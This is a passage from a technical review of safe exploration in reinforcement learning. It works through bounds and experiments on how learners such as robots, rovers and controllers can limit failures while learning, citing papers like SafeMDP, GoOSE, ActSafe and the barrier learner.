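A learner escapes the dilemma if it can rule out one of the two worlds without trying the action. Sometimes this takes very little prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can tell that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

Knowing the failure set is not enough for the robot to avoid failing while it learns. It may know that landing in the river counts as failure but not whether crossing the bridge will land it there. It would need to know already which actions are safe in which states, which would leave it nothing to learn about safety.

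A learner with a safe starting region, or a fallback action that is safe in every state, can avoid failure indefinitely by abstaining, but it then learns nothing about what lies outside the region. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) reviews earlier work that makes such assumptions. One paper it cites assumes a known safe action in every state, and others assume a complete safe policy whose true cost the learner knows.

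A learner can use smoothness to infer that some untried actions are safe. Suppose an action has a safety value of +10, and the learner knows that the value changes by at most 4 for each unit of change in the action. Every action within 2.5 units then has a value of at least 0, so the learner knows it is safe without trying it. Methods that expand outward from a safe region rely on this reasoning.

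A model of the system lets the learner calculate where an untried action leads. However, someone has to establish that the model is right, and the two-worlds argument applies again to any untested part of the model.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) shows how a learner can use smoothness to fail less often. The paper measures a state's safety by the quantity of actions that still allow the system to avoid failure. In its simplest example, a hovering spaceship has one such action at a certain height and none at the next height down, where it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. A safe-or-unsafe label gives no warning before this boundary, whereas the measure shrinks towards zero as the system approaches it. A learner that assumes the measure is smooth can therefore estimate where the boundary lies before crossing it.

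They learned the measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at untried points from nearby data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. One test used a simulated runner with a springy leg, which chose its leg angle once per stride. The learner started from a cautious estimate around a known gait. After 500 samples, it had found nearly all the safe state-action pairs (each a state and an action taken in it), with a failure rate of 8%, or about 40 failures. It needed few or no failures along most of the boundary, but had many more along one edge where the measure drops abruptly. That edge came from physically impossible combinations, such as starting underground, which the simulation counted as failures. An abrupt drop among physically possible combinations would break the smoothness assumption in the same way.

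The second test, a simulated spaceship, began with a deliberately poor estimate and also had an 8% failure rate, over 250 samples. Heim and colleagues do not guarantee safety before the measure converges. They recommend the method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small legged robots.

### Dangers that a learner can ignore

Missing a safe action is not always a loss. A filter for one task policy only has to exclude the critical set described earlier, which contains the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the action the policy proposes as the nearest safe action is.

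For the car 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, only full braking at 5 m/s² is safe. If the task policy proposes braking at 3 m/s², the nearest safe action is 2 m/s² away. The critical actions are braking rates from 1 m/s² up to, but not including, 5 m/s². Wrongly classifying 0.5 m/s² as safe does no harm, because full braking is closer to the proposal and the filter will choose it instead.

Massiani and colleagues prove that if the set of permitted actions includes the nearest safe action in each safe state, the filter behaves correctly in all of those states if and only if the set excludes every critical action. The set can still exclude safe actions that the filter would never choose, or include unsafe actions that aren't critical. If a learner makes only these errors, it loses nothing by never finding out which of two possible environments it is in.

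The learner still has to identify the critical actions, which are the ones the task policy tends towards. Massiani and colleagues propose "greedy" exploration, in which the learner stays as close to the task policy as its current estimate permits. If the estimate wrongly permits a critical action, the learner keeps returning to that area until it has excluded the action. This concentrates failures where they are informative but doesn't prevent them. In the hovercraft test described earlier, the last of the four failures came in run 15 of 20.

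The saving also depends on a sensible task policy. When Massiani and colleagues replaced theirs with one that chose actions at random, every unsafe action available in a safe state became critical. The learner then had to recover nearly the whole set of safe pairs, and after 197 samples it was missing 9% of them, compared with 43% under the original policy. In most reinforcement learning, the task policy is still being learned, so the critical set changes with it. The paper leaves open how many samples this would require.

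### How many tries expose a dangerous action

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner risk damage and counts how much occurs. It begins with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and no choice affects the next one. Each action does damage with its own fixed probability μ, and only actions with μ = 0 count as safe. The learner tries actions at random and permanently discards any that does damage.

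The average number of tries, N, that it takes to expose a dangerous action follows from a short argument. The first try always happens. With probability 1 − μ it does no damage, and the learner is back where it started. Therefore N = 1 + (1 − μ)N, which gives

N = 1/μ.

On average, an action that does damage half the time first does so on the second try, and one that does damage once in a million tries first does so on the millionth.

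Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, each doing damage with probability μ = 0.01 per try, and the learner chooses with equal probability from the actions it has not discarded. On average, it will make 1,000 dangerous tries, called its exposure, before it has found all 10. Only 10 of these tries do damage, because the learner discards an action the first time it does damage. Finding all 10 takes about 27,400 tries on average, since most tries go to safe actions and the last few dangerous ones are rarely chosen.

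The average exposure therefore stays finite however long the learner continues. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with the search for the most rewarding action, in which the number of inferior choices must keep growing with the logarithm of time. Comparing two rewards requires ever more precise estimates, whereas one instance of damage proves that an action is unsafe.

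But the learner cannot tell when it has finished. An action with μ = 0.01 has about a 5% chance of doing no damage in 300 tries, and if that happens, the learner cannot distinguish it from a safe one. Unless the learner knows a lower limit on the damage probability of dangerous actions, no number of harmless tries can prove an action safe.

A designer may also tolerate a small risk and count an action as safe if its damage probability is at most some μ above zero. A single instance of damage then does not prove that an action is unsafe. After each try, the learner compares the likelihood of the action's record under a damage probability of μ with its likelihood under μ − ε. It discards the action once the first likelihood is at least 1/α times the second. An action whose damage probability is μ − ε or less then has at most an α chance of being discarded.

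With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the bound that Castellano and colleagues prove for this test is about 146 tries on average for each dangerous action. If the action's damage probability is just above 10%, about 15 of those tries do damage. Reducing ε to 0.01, to tell acceptable actions from slightly unacceptable ones, raises the bound to about 5,070 tries.

### The barrier learner

In most systems, damage may come several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues extend their method to this case with a table B(s, a). Each entry is either 0, meaning the learner presumes the state-action pair safe, or −∞, meaning it has found the pair unsafe. Every entry starts at 0.

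At each step, the barrier learner draws a pair at random from those still at 0 and observes the next state s′ and a damage signal d, which is 1 if damage occurred and 0 otherwise. It then updates the table:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

Damage immediately marks a state-action pair as unsafe, since log(1 − 1) is −∞. The pair also becomes unsafe if it leads to a state in which every action is already marked −∞. Otherwise both added terms are 0 and the pair's value doesn't change. The table never averages good outcomes with bad ones, so a single bad outcome is enough to mark a pair unsafe. A safe pair never produces a bad outcome, so its value can never reach −∞.

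As in Q-learning, this information travels back only one step per update. The learner can mark actions two steps before an unavoidable impact as dangerous only after it has found that every action one step before the impact causes damage.

The lag L measures how long this chain can be. Castellano and colleagues sort the doomed states into layers. The first contains states in which every action carries some risk of immediate damage. Each later layer contains the remaining states in which every action carries some risk of landing in an earlier layer. L is the number of layers. The expected number of samples until the table is correct is at most

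(L + 1) · |S||A|/ρ · log(|S||A| + 1).

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any outcome, so the learner may need about 1/ρ tries of an unsafe pair to discover that it is unsafe, as in the bandit case. The logarithm comes from waiting for the last few unsafe pairs to come up in random draws. The factor L + 1 arises because the learner may have to go through this process once for each layer, and once more for the unsafe actions available in safe states.

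The method was tested on a simulated robot moving at 0.5 m/s in a room of 5 by 5 metres with an obstacle in the middle. Each position coordinate was divided into 21 values, and the heading and steering command into 8 values each, which gives 21 × 21 × 8 × 8 = 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot's motion has no randomness, so ρ = 1. If L is 10, a value chosen for illustration, the bound is 11 × 28,224 × 10.25, or about 3.2 million samples. A tighter version in the paper's appendix uses the layer sizes and gives at most 2.6 million.

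Castellano and colleagues ran 2 million episodes of up to 100 steps each, or at most 200 million samples. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to a learner that draws every pair afresh. In the experiment, the robot started from a random state and continued from wherever it arrived. The experiment also rounded the robot's position to a grid, so the same pair could lead to different squares, and the effective ρ is probably below 1.

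In a second task, an agent that had already learned this table reached a goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000. But learning the table had taken 2 million episodes.

Learning what is unsafe can take far fewer samples than learning what is best. According to Castellano and colleagues, the number of samples needed to learn a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best grows as |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²), where γ is the discount factor. For the same grid with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and ε = 1, this is about 28 billion samples before constants and logarithms. The barrier learner's bound is nearly 9,000 times smaller, but it depends on ρ, which does not appear in the formula above, and the two bounds would be equal if ρ were about 1 in 9,000.

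### Testing the bound

The bound assumes the learner can try any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, but a real car has to drive to reach a state such as 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, and it may not be able to continue after a crash. The guarantee is therefore best suited to settings where failures do no harm.

The bound is a very weak limit on exposure. Castellano and colleagues derive it by observing that a learner cannot make more unsafe tries than total tries. In the bandit example, this would give a bound of 27,400, while the true average is 1,000. They acknowledge that it is loose and present it mainly as proof that the number of unsafe tries is finite.

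The algorithm's rules give a better limit on actual damage. Once a pair has caused damage, the learner never draws it again, so the robot in the room could collide at most 28,224 times. If outcomes are certain, the number of collisions equals the number of pairs that lead directly into an obstacle or wall. Each of these pairs has to cause damage once because, with a table, a collision at one point along a wall gives the learner no information about the next point. The learner can find the other unsafe pairs without further damage by recognising the states they lead to.

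The bound on samples grows without limit as damage becomes rarer. If ρ is one in a million, the 3.2 million samples become 3.2 trillion, which would take a simulator about a century to produce at 1,000 samples a second. The number of collisions does not grow in the same way, since each unsafe pair causes damage at most once before the learner drops it. That limit is reassuring only when the damage is minor, such as a dented bumper rather than a plane crash.

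### When violations never stop

The exposure stays finite because damage is unmistakable. If the learner has to judge danger from noisy measurements, it may keep violating the constraint forever. Xiong and colleagues study this case. Each state has an unknown cost between 0 and 1, which the learner measures with noise, and a state is unsafe if its true cost exceeds a threshold. Xiong and colleagues add up the excess over the threshold at every step, so steps below the threshold don't offset violations.

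A learner whose average loss of reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks to zero must in the worst case commit violations. Their total provably grows at least in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. The two-worlds argument suggests that a learner could avoid these violations by giving up on improvement.

The square root comes from states that are only slightly unsafe. Recognising that a state exceeds the threshold by Δ takes about 1/Δ² noisy measurements. Each visit adds Δ to the total excess, so identifying the state adds about 1/Δ, which grows as Δ shrinks. But in T steps the learner can visit each of the S states only about T/S times, so the worst case is an excess of around √(S/T). That adds √(T/S) per state, or √(ST) over all S states. With 100 states and a million steps, the total is about 10,000, ignoring constants. Over 100 million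 steps, it rises to 100,000, although the average per step falls from 1% to 0.1%.

If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the total stops growing. Xiong and colleagues prove a limit of S/gap + S²AH² for their algorithm, ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. The second term can be read as the amount added when an action leads to a next state that the learner has never seen it produce. Each such discovery can spoil at most one episode.

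The choice of failure set therefore affects whether the learner can stop failing. It can stop causing collisions or falls, because these are unmistakable, but it may keep exceeding an engine temperature limit of 120 degrees by a fraction of a degree indefinitely. A designer who wants such violations to end has to accept a margin within which the learner also rejects some safe states, just as the bandit test required the slack ε.

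### A network with only two answers

A table with one entry per pair cannot represent a system with many continuous variables. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train a neural network to give each pair a safe-or-unsafe label instead. The paper uses 1 for unsafe. With 1 meaning safe, its equation is

C(s, a) = k(s) · max over a′ of C(s′, a′),

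where k(s) is 0 in the failure set and 1 elsewhere. An action is safe if the present state is not a failure and the next state offers at least one safe action. The equation has no discount factor, so it does not shift the boundary between safe and doomed states. For a system without randomness, the barrier learner's values are simply the logarithms of these labels.

Without a discount, the equation has several solutions, like the safety Bellman equation discussed earlier, but here the only useless one is the one that labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution marks out a region that cannot be reached from outside and in which the system can stay safe for ever from any state in it. The region may leave out some safe states.

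The training data always include pairs the designer already knows to be safe, to keep the network from settling on the useless solution. In the test, these pairs came from a small grid of states around the upright position of a simulated pendulum, which failed if it fell past the horizontal. The learner chose at random from the actions the network labelled safe. After every 10 episodes, it retrained the network until the labels agreed with the equation on all the data.

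Over five repetitions, this method had significantly fewer failures during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.9999, though it still had some. After training, it was almost perfectly safe. The discounted method was as safe only with a strict threshold, which permitted fewer actions for the pendulum.

The difference during training may not come entirely from the equation. The published settings give the discounted method an exploration factor that starts at 0.95 and falls only to 0.57. If this is the share of actions chosen at random, many of that method's training actions were not screened by its critic.

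The known safe data prevent a false alarm from spreading everywhere, but they don't show where the danger begins, so the pendulum still had to fall for the network to learn that. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a limit on the probability of failure throughout training, but it also reports some failures when the permitted probability is zero, mainly because its network is inaccurate early on.

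### What zero violation costs

Research on constrained Markov decision processes gives the most precise results on how many samples a learner needs, but its "zero violation" does not mean zero failures. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two goals. In both, the learner must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy that meets the constraint. Relaxed feasibility lets the learned policy violate the constraint by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

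The difference depends on the Slater constant ζ, which measures how much room the constraint leaves. If the expected cost may be at most b, then ζ is the difference between b and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Ignoring logarithms, the sample requirements are as follows:

| Access to the system | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair on request, discount factor γ (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |
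| Complete episodes of H steps (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes |

The relaxed requirement is the same as for unconstrained learning. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can remove the difference.

The learner needs the extra samples because it must keep a safety margin. Its estimates contain errors, so it has to aim for a limit somewhat below b. Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, Δ can be no larger than about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the learner has to estimate costs to the same accuracy. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which multiplies the relaxed requirement by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

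Later work finds the same dependence on ζ in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages, tightens the constraint by εζ/32, and again obtains a strict bound that grows as 1/ζ². In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is the most room any policy can leave on its tightest constraint, so one demanding constraint can make ζ very small even if the others are loose.

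These formulas give discouraging sample requirements when the cost is the number of crashes. The best policy never crashes, so ζ equals the limit b. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 expected crashes, meeting the constraint exactly takes about 100 million times as many samples as the relaxed goal. Reducing the limit to 0.001 multiplies that ratio by another 100. At a limit of zero, ζ is also zero and the strict bound no longer applies. The barrier learner can handle a limit of zero because it only has to find which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur, but its bound then depends on ρ.

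All of these guarantees concern the learner's final policy. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm begins by drawing the same number of samples from every pair, including those that lead to certain failure. If 1,000 of the pairs are unsafe and the algorithm draws 10,000 samples from each, it samples unsafe pairs 10 million times before producing a policy with zero violation.

Liu and colleagues replace these free samples with complete episodes, as a real system would require. To encourage exploration, however, their algorithm underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so those actions look safer than the data suggest. They measure violation during learning by summing the differences between expected cost and the limit over all episodes, so cautious episodes can cancel out dangerous ones.

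## Can a learner explore outward from a region known to be safe?

A learner can safely expand a region already known to be safe if it knows how quickly safety can change between neighbouring states. It measures the safety margin at states inside the region, works out which nearby states must also be safe, moves into them and measures again. Researchers have proved that such learners avoid failure with high probability, and have used them to explore simulated Martian terrain and steer a real model car. However, the proofs don't cover the most ambitious experiments, and the newer methods limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour in a run instead of ruling out failure in every state.

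### Expanding along a line

Suppose a robot stands on a straight track with a drop somewhere ahead. It can measure its safety margin only where it stands, but it is given the margin's Lipschitz constant, which means that the margin changes by at most 4 per metre. If the robot measures a margin of 2, the next half metre must be safe, because the margin cannot reach zero in a shorter distance. The robot can then move that far and measure again.

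If the true margin at x metres is 2 − x, the drop begins at 2 metres. At 0.5 metres the robot measures a margin of 1.5, which certifies another 0.375 metres. Each measurement certifies a quarter of the remaining distance, so the robot needs 11 measurements to certify the track to within 10 centimetres of the drop. If it knew that the margin changes by at most 1 per metre, the first measurement would certify the full 2 metres. An overcautious constant requires extra measurements but does not make the robot less safe.

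Noise in the readings shortens the steps the robot can safely take. If a reading can be wrong by 0.2, the robot has to assume that its first margin is only 1.8, which certifies a step of 0.45 metres. If its readings happen to be accurate, it will never get past 1.8 metres, because a reading of 0.2 there could mean a margin of zero.

The error bars usually come from a Gaussian process, the statistical method introduced earlier. The designer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the margins at two positions are correlated, depending on the distance between them. The process then uses the data to compute a mean and a standard deviation for the margin at every position. The learner takes the mean minus a few standard deviations as the lowest plausible margin, and the mean plus the same amount as the highest.

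Suppose that before any measurement the margin has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the robot then measures a margin of 2 with negligible noise. At a position whose correlation with the measured one is ρ, the mean becomes 2ρ and the standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). With error bars of two standard deviations, the lowest plausible margin is positive wherever ρ exceeds 0.71. For a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.6 metres, that includes positions up to about half a metre away. Like the Lipschitz constant, the length scale determines how far from a measurement the robot can infer safety, so the designer has to get it right.

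### Certifying the way back

A rover can roll into a crater without breaking any rule and then be stuck because every slope out is too steep, so a positive margin is not enough. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore defined safe exploration through ergodicity, the ability to get from any state to any other. Enforcing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all large problems. The paper's algorithm is efficient but may explore less than it safely could.

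Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, made the problem easier by assuming that the learner knows where each action leads and lacks only the margins. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats five steps:

1. Compute the lowest and highest plausible margin of every state.
2. Certify each state whose distance from some state in the current safe set, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant, is no more than that state's lowest plausible margin.
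3. Of the certified states, keep those that the learner can reach in one step from the safe set and from which it can return through certified states.
4. Find the "expanders", which are states in the safe set where a sufficiently good measurement would certify at least one new state.
5. Travel by the shortest certified route to the expander with the widest error bars, and measure the margin there.

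SafeMDP stops when no expanders remain or when their error bars are all narrower than a chosen accuracy. Every state it has kept has V ≥ 0, because the learner can return from there to the starting set and stay there forever. SafeMDP therefore learns the sign of V from the inside of the safe set outward, but it does not learn the magnitude of V. It also cannot tell which uncertified states are safe and which are doomed.

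Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the learner never visits an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has also found every state that any learner could certify as safe from the same start to the same accuracy. They tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on a 120 by 70 metre map of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that a rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move.

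The rover did worse when any part of the method was removed. Without the requirement that it always have a way back, it soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without the preference for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment used much narrower error bars than the theorem requires. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives error bars of more than 400 standard deviations by round 525. The experiment used about 1.4, and a normally distributed value falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues chose the narrower error bars to show that less cautious settings can be safe in practice, and they also tuned the kernel. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one map and a slope limit with a five-degree margin.

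### Unknown dynamics and specific goals

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the learner knows where its actions lead. An engineer supplies a rough model of the system, and a Gaussian process learns the model's errors. Safety depends on a Lyapunov function, v, which is like height in a valley, with a value of zero at a target state and positive values everywhere else. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually settles at the target.

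In each round, the method looks for the policy that gives the largest c it can certify under the worst plausible dynamics. It then tries the most uncertain action whose outcome is sure to stay inside the region, using the policy to recover if needed. The test used a simulated pendulum, balanced upright by a motor too weak to bring it back beyond a certain angle. The rough model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay within the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. As in the Mars test, the error bars were narrower than in the theory.

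Both methods are designed to map the whole safe region, including parts that the task will never use. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which explores only as far as a goal requires. An algorithm with no safety features proposes a state to visit. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states certified as safe and an optimistic set of states that could still turn out to be safe. If the proposed state is in the pessimistic set, the learner goes there. If it is only in the optimistic set, the learner measures certified states that could help determine whether it is safe. If the proposed state drops out of the optimistic set, the algorithm has to propose another.

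GoOSE also makes fuller use of each measurement. If the measurements already show that a chain of 20 states is safe, SafeMDP adds them to its safe set one per round, while GoOSE adds them all at once. In 800 simulated grid worlds, GoOSE needed 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a path to a goal, and on maps of 16 sites on Mars it needed 30% as many. Its worst-case bound is no better than SafeMDP's, because some goals require exploring everything.

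### From safe states to safe policies

Listing safe states becomes impractical for a robot with many variables. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates the safety of whole policies. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost over an episode stays below a limit. This is the notion of safety used in constrained Markov decision processes, and it is weaker because it limits cost only on average.

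ActSafe considers every model of the system that is consistent with the data so far. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost would stay within the limit under the worst of these models. From the accepted policies, it runs the one likely to pass through the most uncertain states. After a set number of episodes, it stops seeking uncertain states and maximises reward. The early exploration is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to certify it.

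The proof assumes that the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, that the noise is Gaussian, that the dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, and that the learner starts with at least one safe policy. Under these conditions, every episode stays within the limit with high probability, and the learner eventually finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by expansion. The bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64.

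Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so ActSafe approximates it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws M random models and requires a policy to meet a slightly tightened limit under each one. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth, and the tightening covers the remaining gap. SBSRL also requires a policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, so the learner does extra exploration only when it would learn too little from pursuing reward alone.

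The proof by Vignola and colleagues needs a starting policy that stays below the limit by some margin under every model the prior knowledge allows. It also needs a known bound, B, on how far the true dynamics differ from the prior model. The required number of models, M, grows rapidly with B. For a system with four state variables and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives at least 9,000 models if B = 2 and about 200 million if B = 3, before including a further term that depends on the accuracy. Vignola and colleagues describe this requirement as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice; their experiments used 30.

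| Test | Model | Starting data | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe: simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | recorded data for the cart-pole | none in ten episodes |
| ActSafe: simulated robot guided by camera | neural networks | 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour | some, but fewer than earlier methods |
| SBSRL: simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | recorded data for the cart-pole | none, except small ones in one cart-pole variant |
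| SBSRL: real model race car | five neural networks | 25,000 recorded steps | average cost stayed within the limit |

The race car is the most realistic test. It made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, over 75 episodes repeated with three random seeds. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the limit was deliberately set to allow gentle bumps against the tyres. That standard is reasonable for a toy car but would be useless for a passenger aircraft. Vignola and colleagues also state that their theorems do not apply to the neural-network version.

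The experiments do show that using error bars improves safety. In both papers, versions that used only the average prediction violated the limit in the Gaussian-process tests, and on the real car such a version incurred higher costs. Pessimism can also reduce reward, as it did on the pendulum, where ActSafe ended with a lower reward than its unsafe competitors.

### Why safe exploration can seem almost free

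In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) study a learner that first explores without any reward and must then produce a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. They conclude that keeping this exploration safe requires almost no additional samples. Their method, SWEET, starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit τ by at least a known amount κ. At first the learner runs only the baseline. Once its model is accurate enough, it also accepts other policies whose estimated cost plus possible error is within the limit, and runs the one it is most uncertain about.

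Without a safety limit, the best known methods need about HS²A/ε² episodes for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and an allowed loss of reward ε. With a limit during exploration, SWEET needs about

(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where Δ is the Slater constant (ζ in the earlier bounds), the room that the limit leaves. Huang and colleagues scale costs so that no episode costs more than 1. If Δ and κ are both around one half, safety multiplies the number of episodes by only a small constant, hence the title.

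Like the earlier bounds, this one grows when disasters must be kept rare. At a limit of 0.01 expected crashes, the factor 1/Δ² is at least 10,000, and at a limit of zero the theorem doesn't apply.

The limit also applies to an average within each episode. With a limit of 0.01 and a baseline that never crashes, a policy may follow the baseline with probability 0.99 and otherwise do something certain to cause a crash. The proof relies on such mixtures, because a small share of a risky policy lets the learner collect information about it while the average cost stays low. For the robot at the untested bridge, this means a 1% chance of crossing in each episode. If the bridge is unsound, 10,000 episodes would cause about 100 falls, and every episode would still count as safe. SWEET needs fewer samples partly because it accepts some risk of failure, which a learner that requires V ≥ 0 cannot do.

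### Zero violations from a moment's history

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, use the strict notion of safety and need hardly any data. They study systems in which

rate of change of the state = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, u is the action, f is the unknown drift and g describes how actions affect the state. They prove that no controller can guarantee safety from a single instantaneous observation, because the drift could be carrying the system out of the safe region at any speed. But any history, however short, is enough. It reveals how fast the state is changing under the last action, and the controller can correct that without knowing f.

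Suppose a robot's distance from a wall is shrinking by 3 metres per second, and each unit of action adds between 1 and 2 metres per second to the distance's rate of change. Adding 4 units of action guarantees that the distance will grow by at least 1 metre per second. The controller does not need to identify whether wind, slope or a faulty wheel caused the drift.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. An engineer has to supply a barrier function that marks out the safe region, along with the directions in which actions move the state and bounds on how strongly they do so. The observations must be free of noise. Most importantly, actions must be able to push the state directly in every direction. The braking car does not meet this condition, because its brakes directly change its speed but not its distance from the wall. With full control and no limit on the size of an action, a system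 can always turn back at the boundary, so there are no doomed states to learn about.

When actions are limited, Ray and colleagues recommend intervening earlier, inside a smaller region. This is sensible, but choosing that region requires knowing how much room the system needs to recover, which V measures. They report zero violations in simulations of a one-variable linear system and a four-variable vehicle model. If the learner acts at separate moments, the guarantee holds only as the interval between those moments shrinks to zero.

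### Where expansion gets stuck

If the robot's track is safe for the first 2 metres, deadly for the next and safe again after that, expansion never reaches the safe region on the far side. Turchetta and colleagues argue that no learner could reach it from the same start without visiting unsafe states, so this limitation is inherent to the problem. Sometimes, though, a learner misses a reachable region because it is too cautious. For example, a narrow strip with a margin of 0.1 is passable, but a learner accurate only to within 0.2 cannot certify it. Vignola and colleagues point out that tightening the limit less can join regions separated in this way.

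SWEET avoids the problem because its learner can gradually increase the share of a distant policy, but the learner may then cross the deadly stretch with a small probability. An engineer who wants the learner to explore the far side without that risk has to supply a second starting point there.

A wrong smoothness constant is more dangerous than a gap, because the learner gets no warning. If the margin can really fall by 8 per metre, the robot's first "safe" step of half a metre could take it to a margin of −2. Its measurements on a gentle slope don't reveal a sudden edge beyond. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate in practice, and their GoOSE experiments used the Gaussian process's error bars instead. This moves the smoothness assumption into the kernel. For Mars, they fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each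 map. They suggest such measurements could come from satellite images, but satellites can't measure where an aircraft will stall.

The defenders generally answer that some such assumption is unavoidable. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that their safety proof works with any model whose error bars are reliable, not only a Gaussian process. Both points are correct, but someone must still show that the error bars are reliable beyond the data. Physical knowledge, such as a maximum slope or motor torque, is a better basis for this than a good fit inside the safe region.

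Methods that list states become impractical in high dimensions, like the classical grid method. With 100 grid points per variable, a drone with twelve variables needs 10²⁴ points. Gaussian processes also become slow, because ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary, and note that the check can run slowly because the last certified policy stays safe in the meantime. ActSafe and SBSRL drop the grid and replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks, using their disagreement as the error bar. This approach extends to camera images and to the 45 numbers that describe the race car's recent history, but there is no guarantee that any of the networks is accurate.

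Finally, someone has to supply the starting set, which can be easy. SafeMDP needs only one safe state with an action that leads back to it. A controller designed from a rough model also often works near its target. Huang and colleagues note that many industries already run rule-based or expert-guided systems that could serve as a baseline, and that a learner could also imitate experts. Vignola and colleagues accept recorded data or a simulator as a source if someone can bound the error. The race car started from about seven minutes of driving by a safe but mediocre policy.

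For the neural-network methods, however, the starting data may already contain the failures that safe exploration is meant to prevent. ActSafe's 200,000-step warm-up, which As and colleagues defend as a realistic stand-in for supervised practice, does not penalise unsafe behaviour. It makes up less than 5% of their data. In their simulated benchmarks, Vignola and colleagues also start from data collected by a possibly unsafe policy. Both groups count violations only after this stage, so a count of zero does not rule out earlier crashes.

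## Can constraints during training keep failures few?

Constraints can make failures rare during training, but they prevent them altogether only if the learner starts with a trustworthy safety filter. A learner that trains its own safety critic fails most often at the beginning, when the critic has had little data. Many papers leave this period out of their headline results because they test only the finished policy, and a policy that never crashes in 1,000 test runs may have crashed 10,000 times during training.

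### A critic that overestimates danger

The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* needs no model, known safe region or backup controller. The environment only signals whether the system has failed. A safety critic learns from this signal to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and is deliberately trained to overestimate it.

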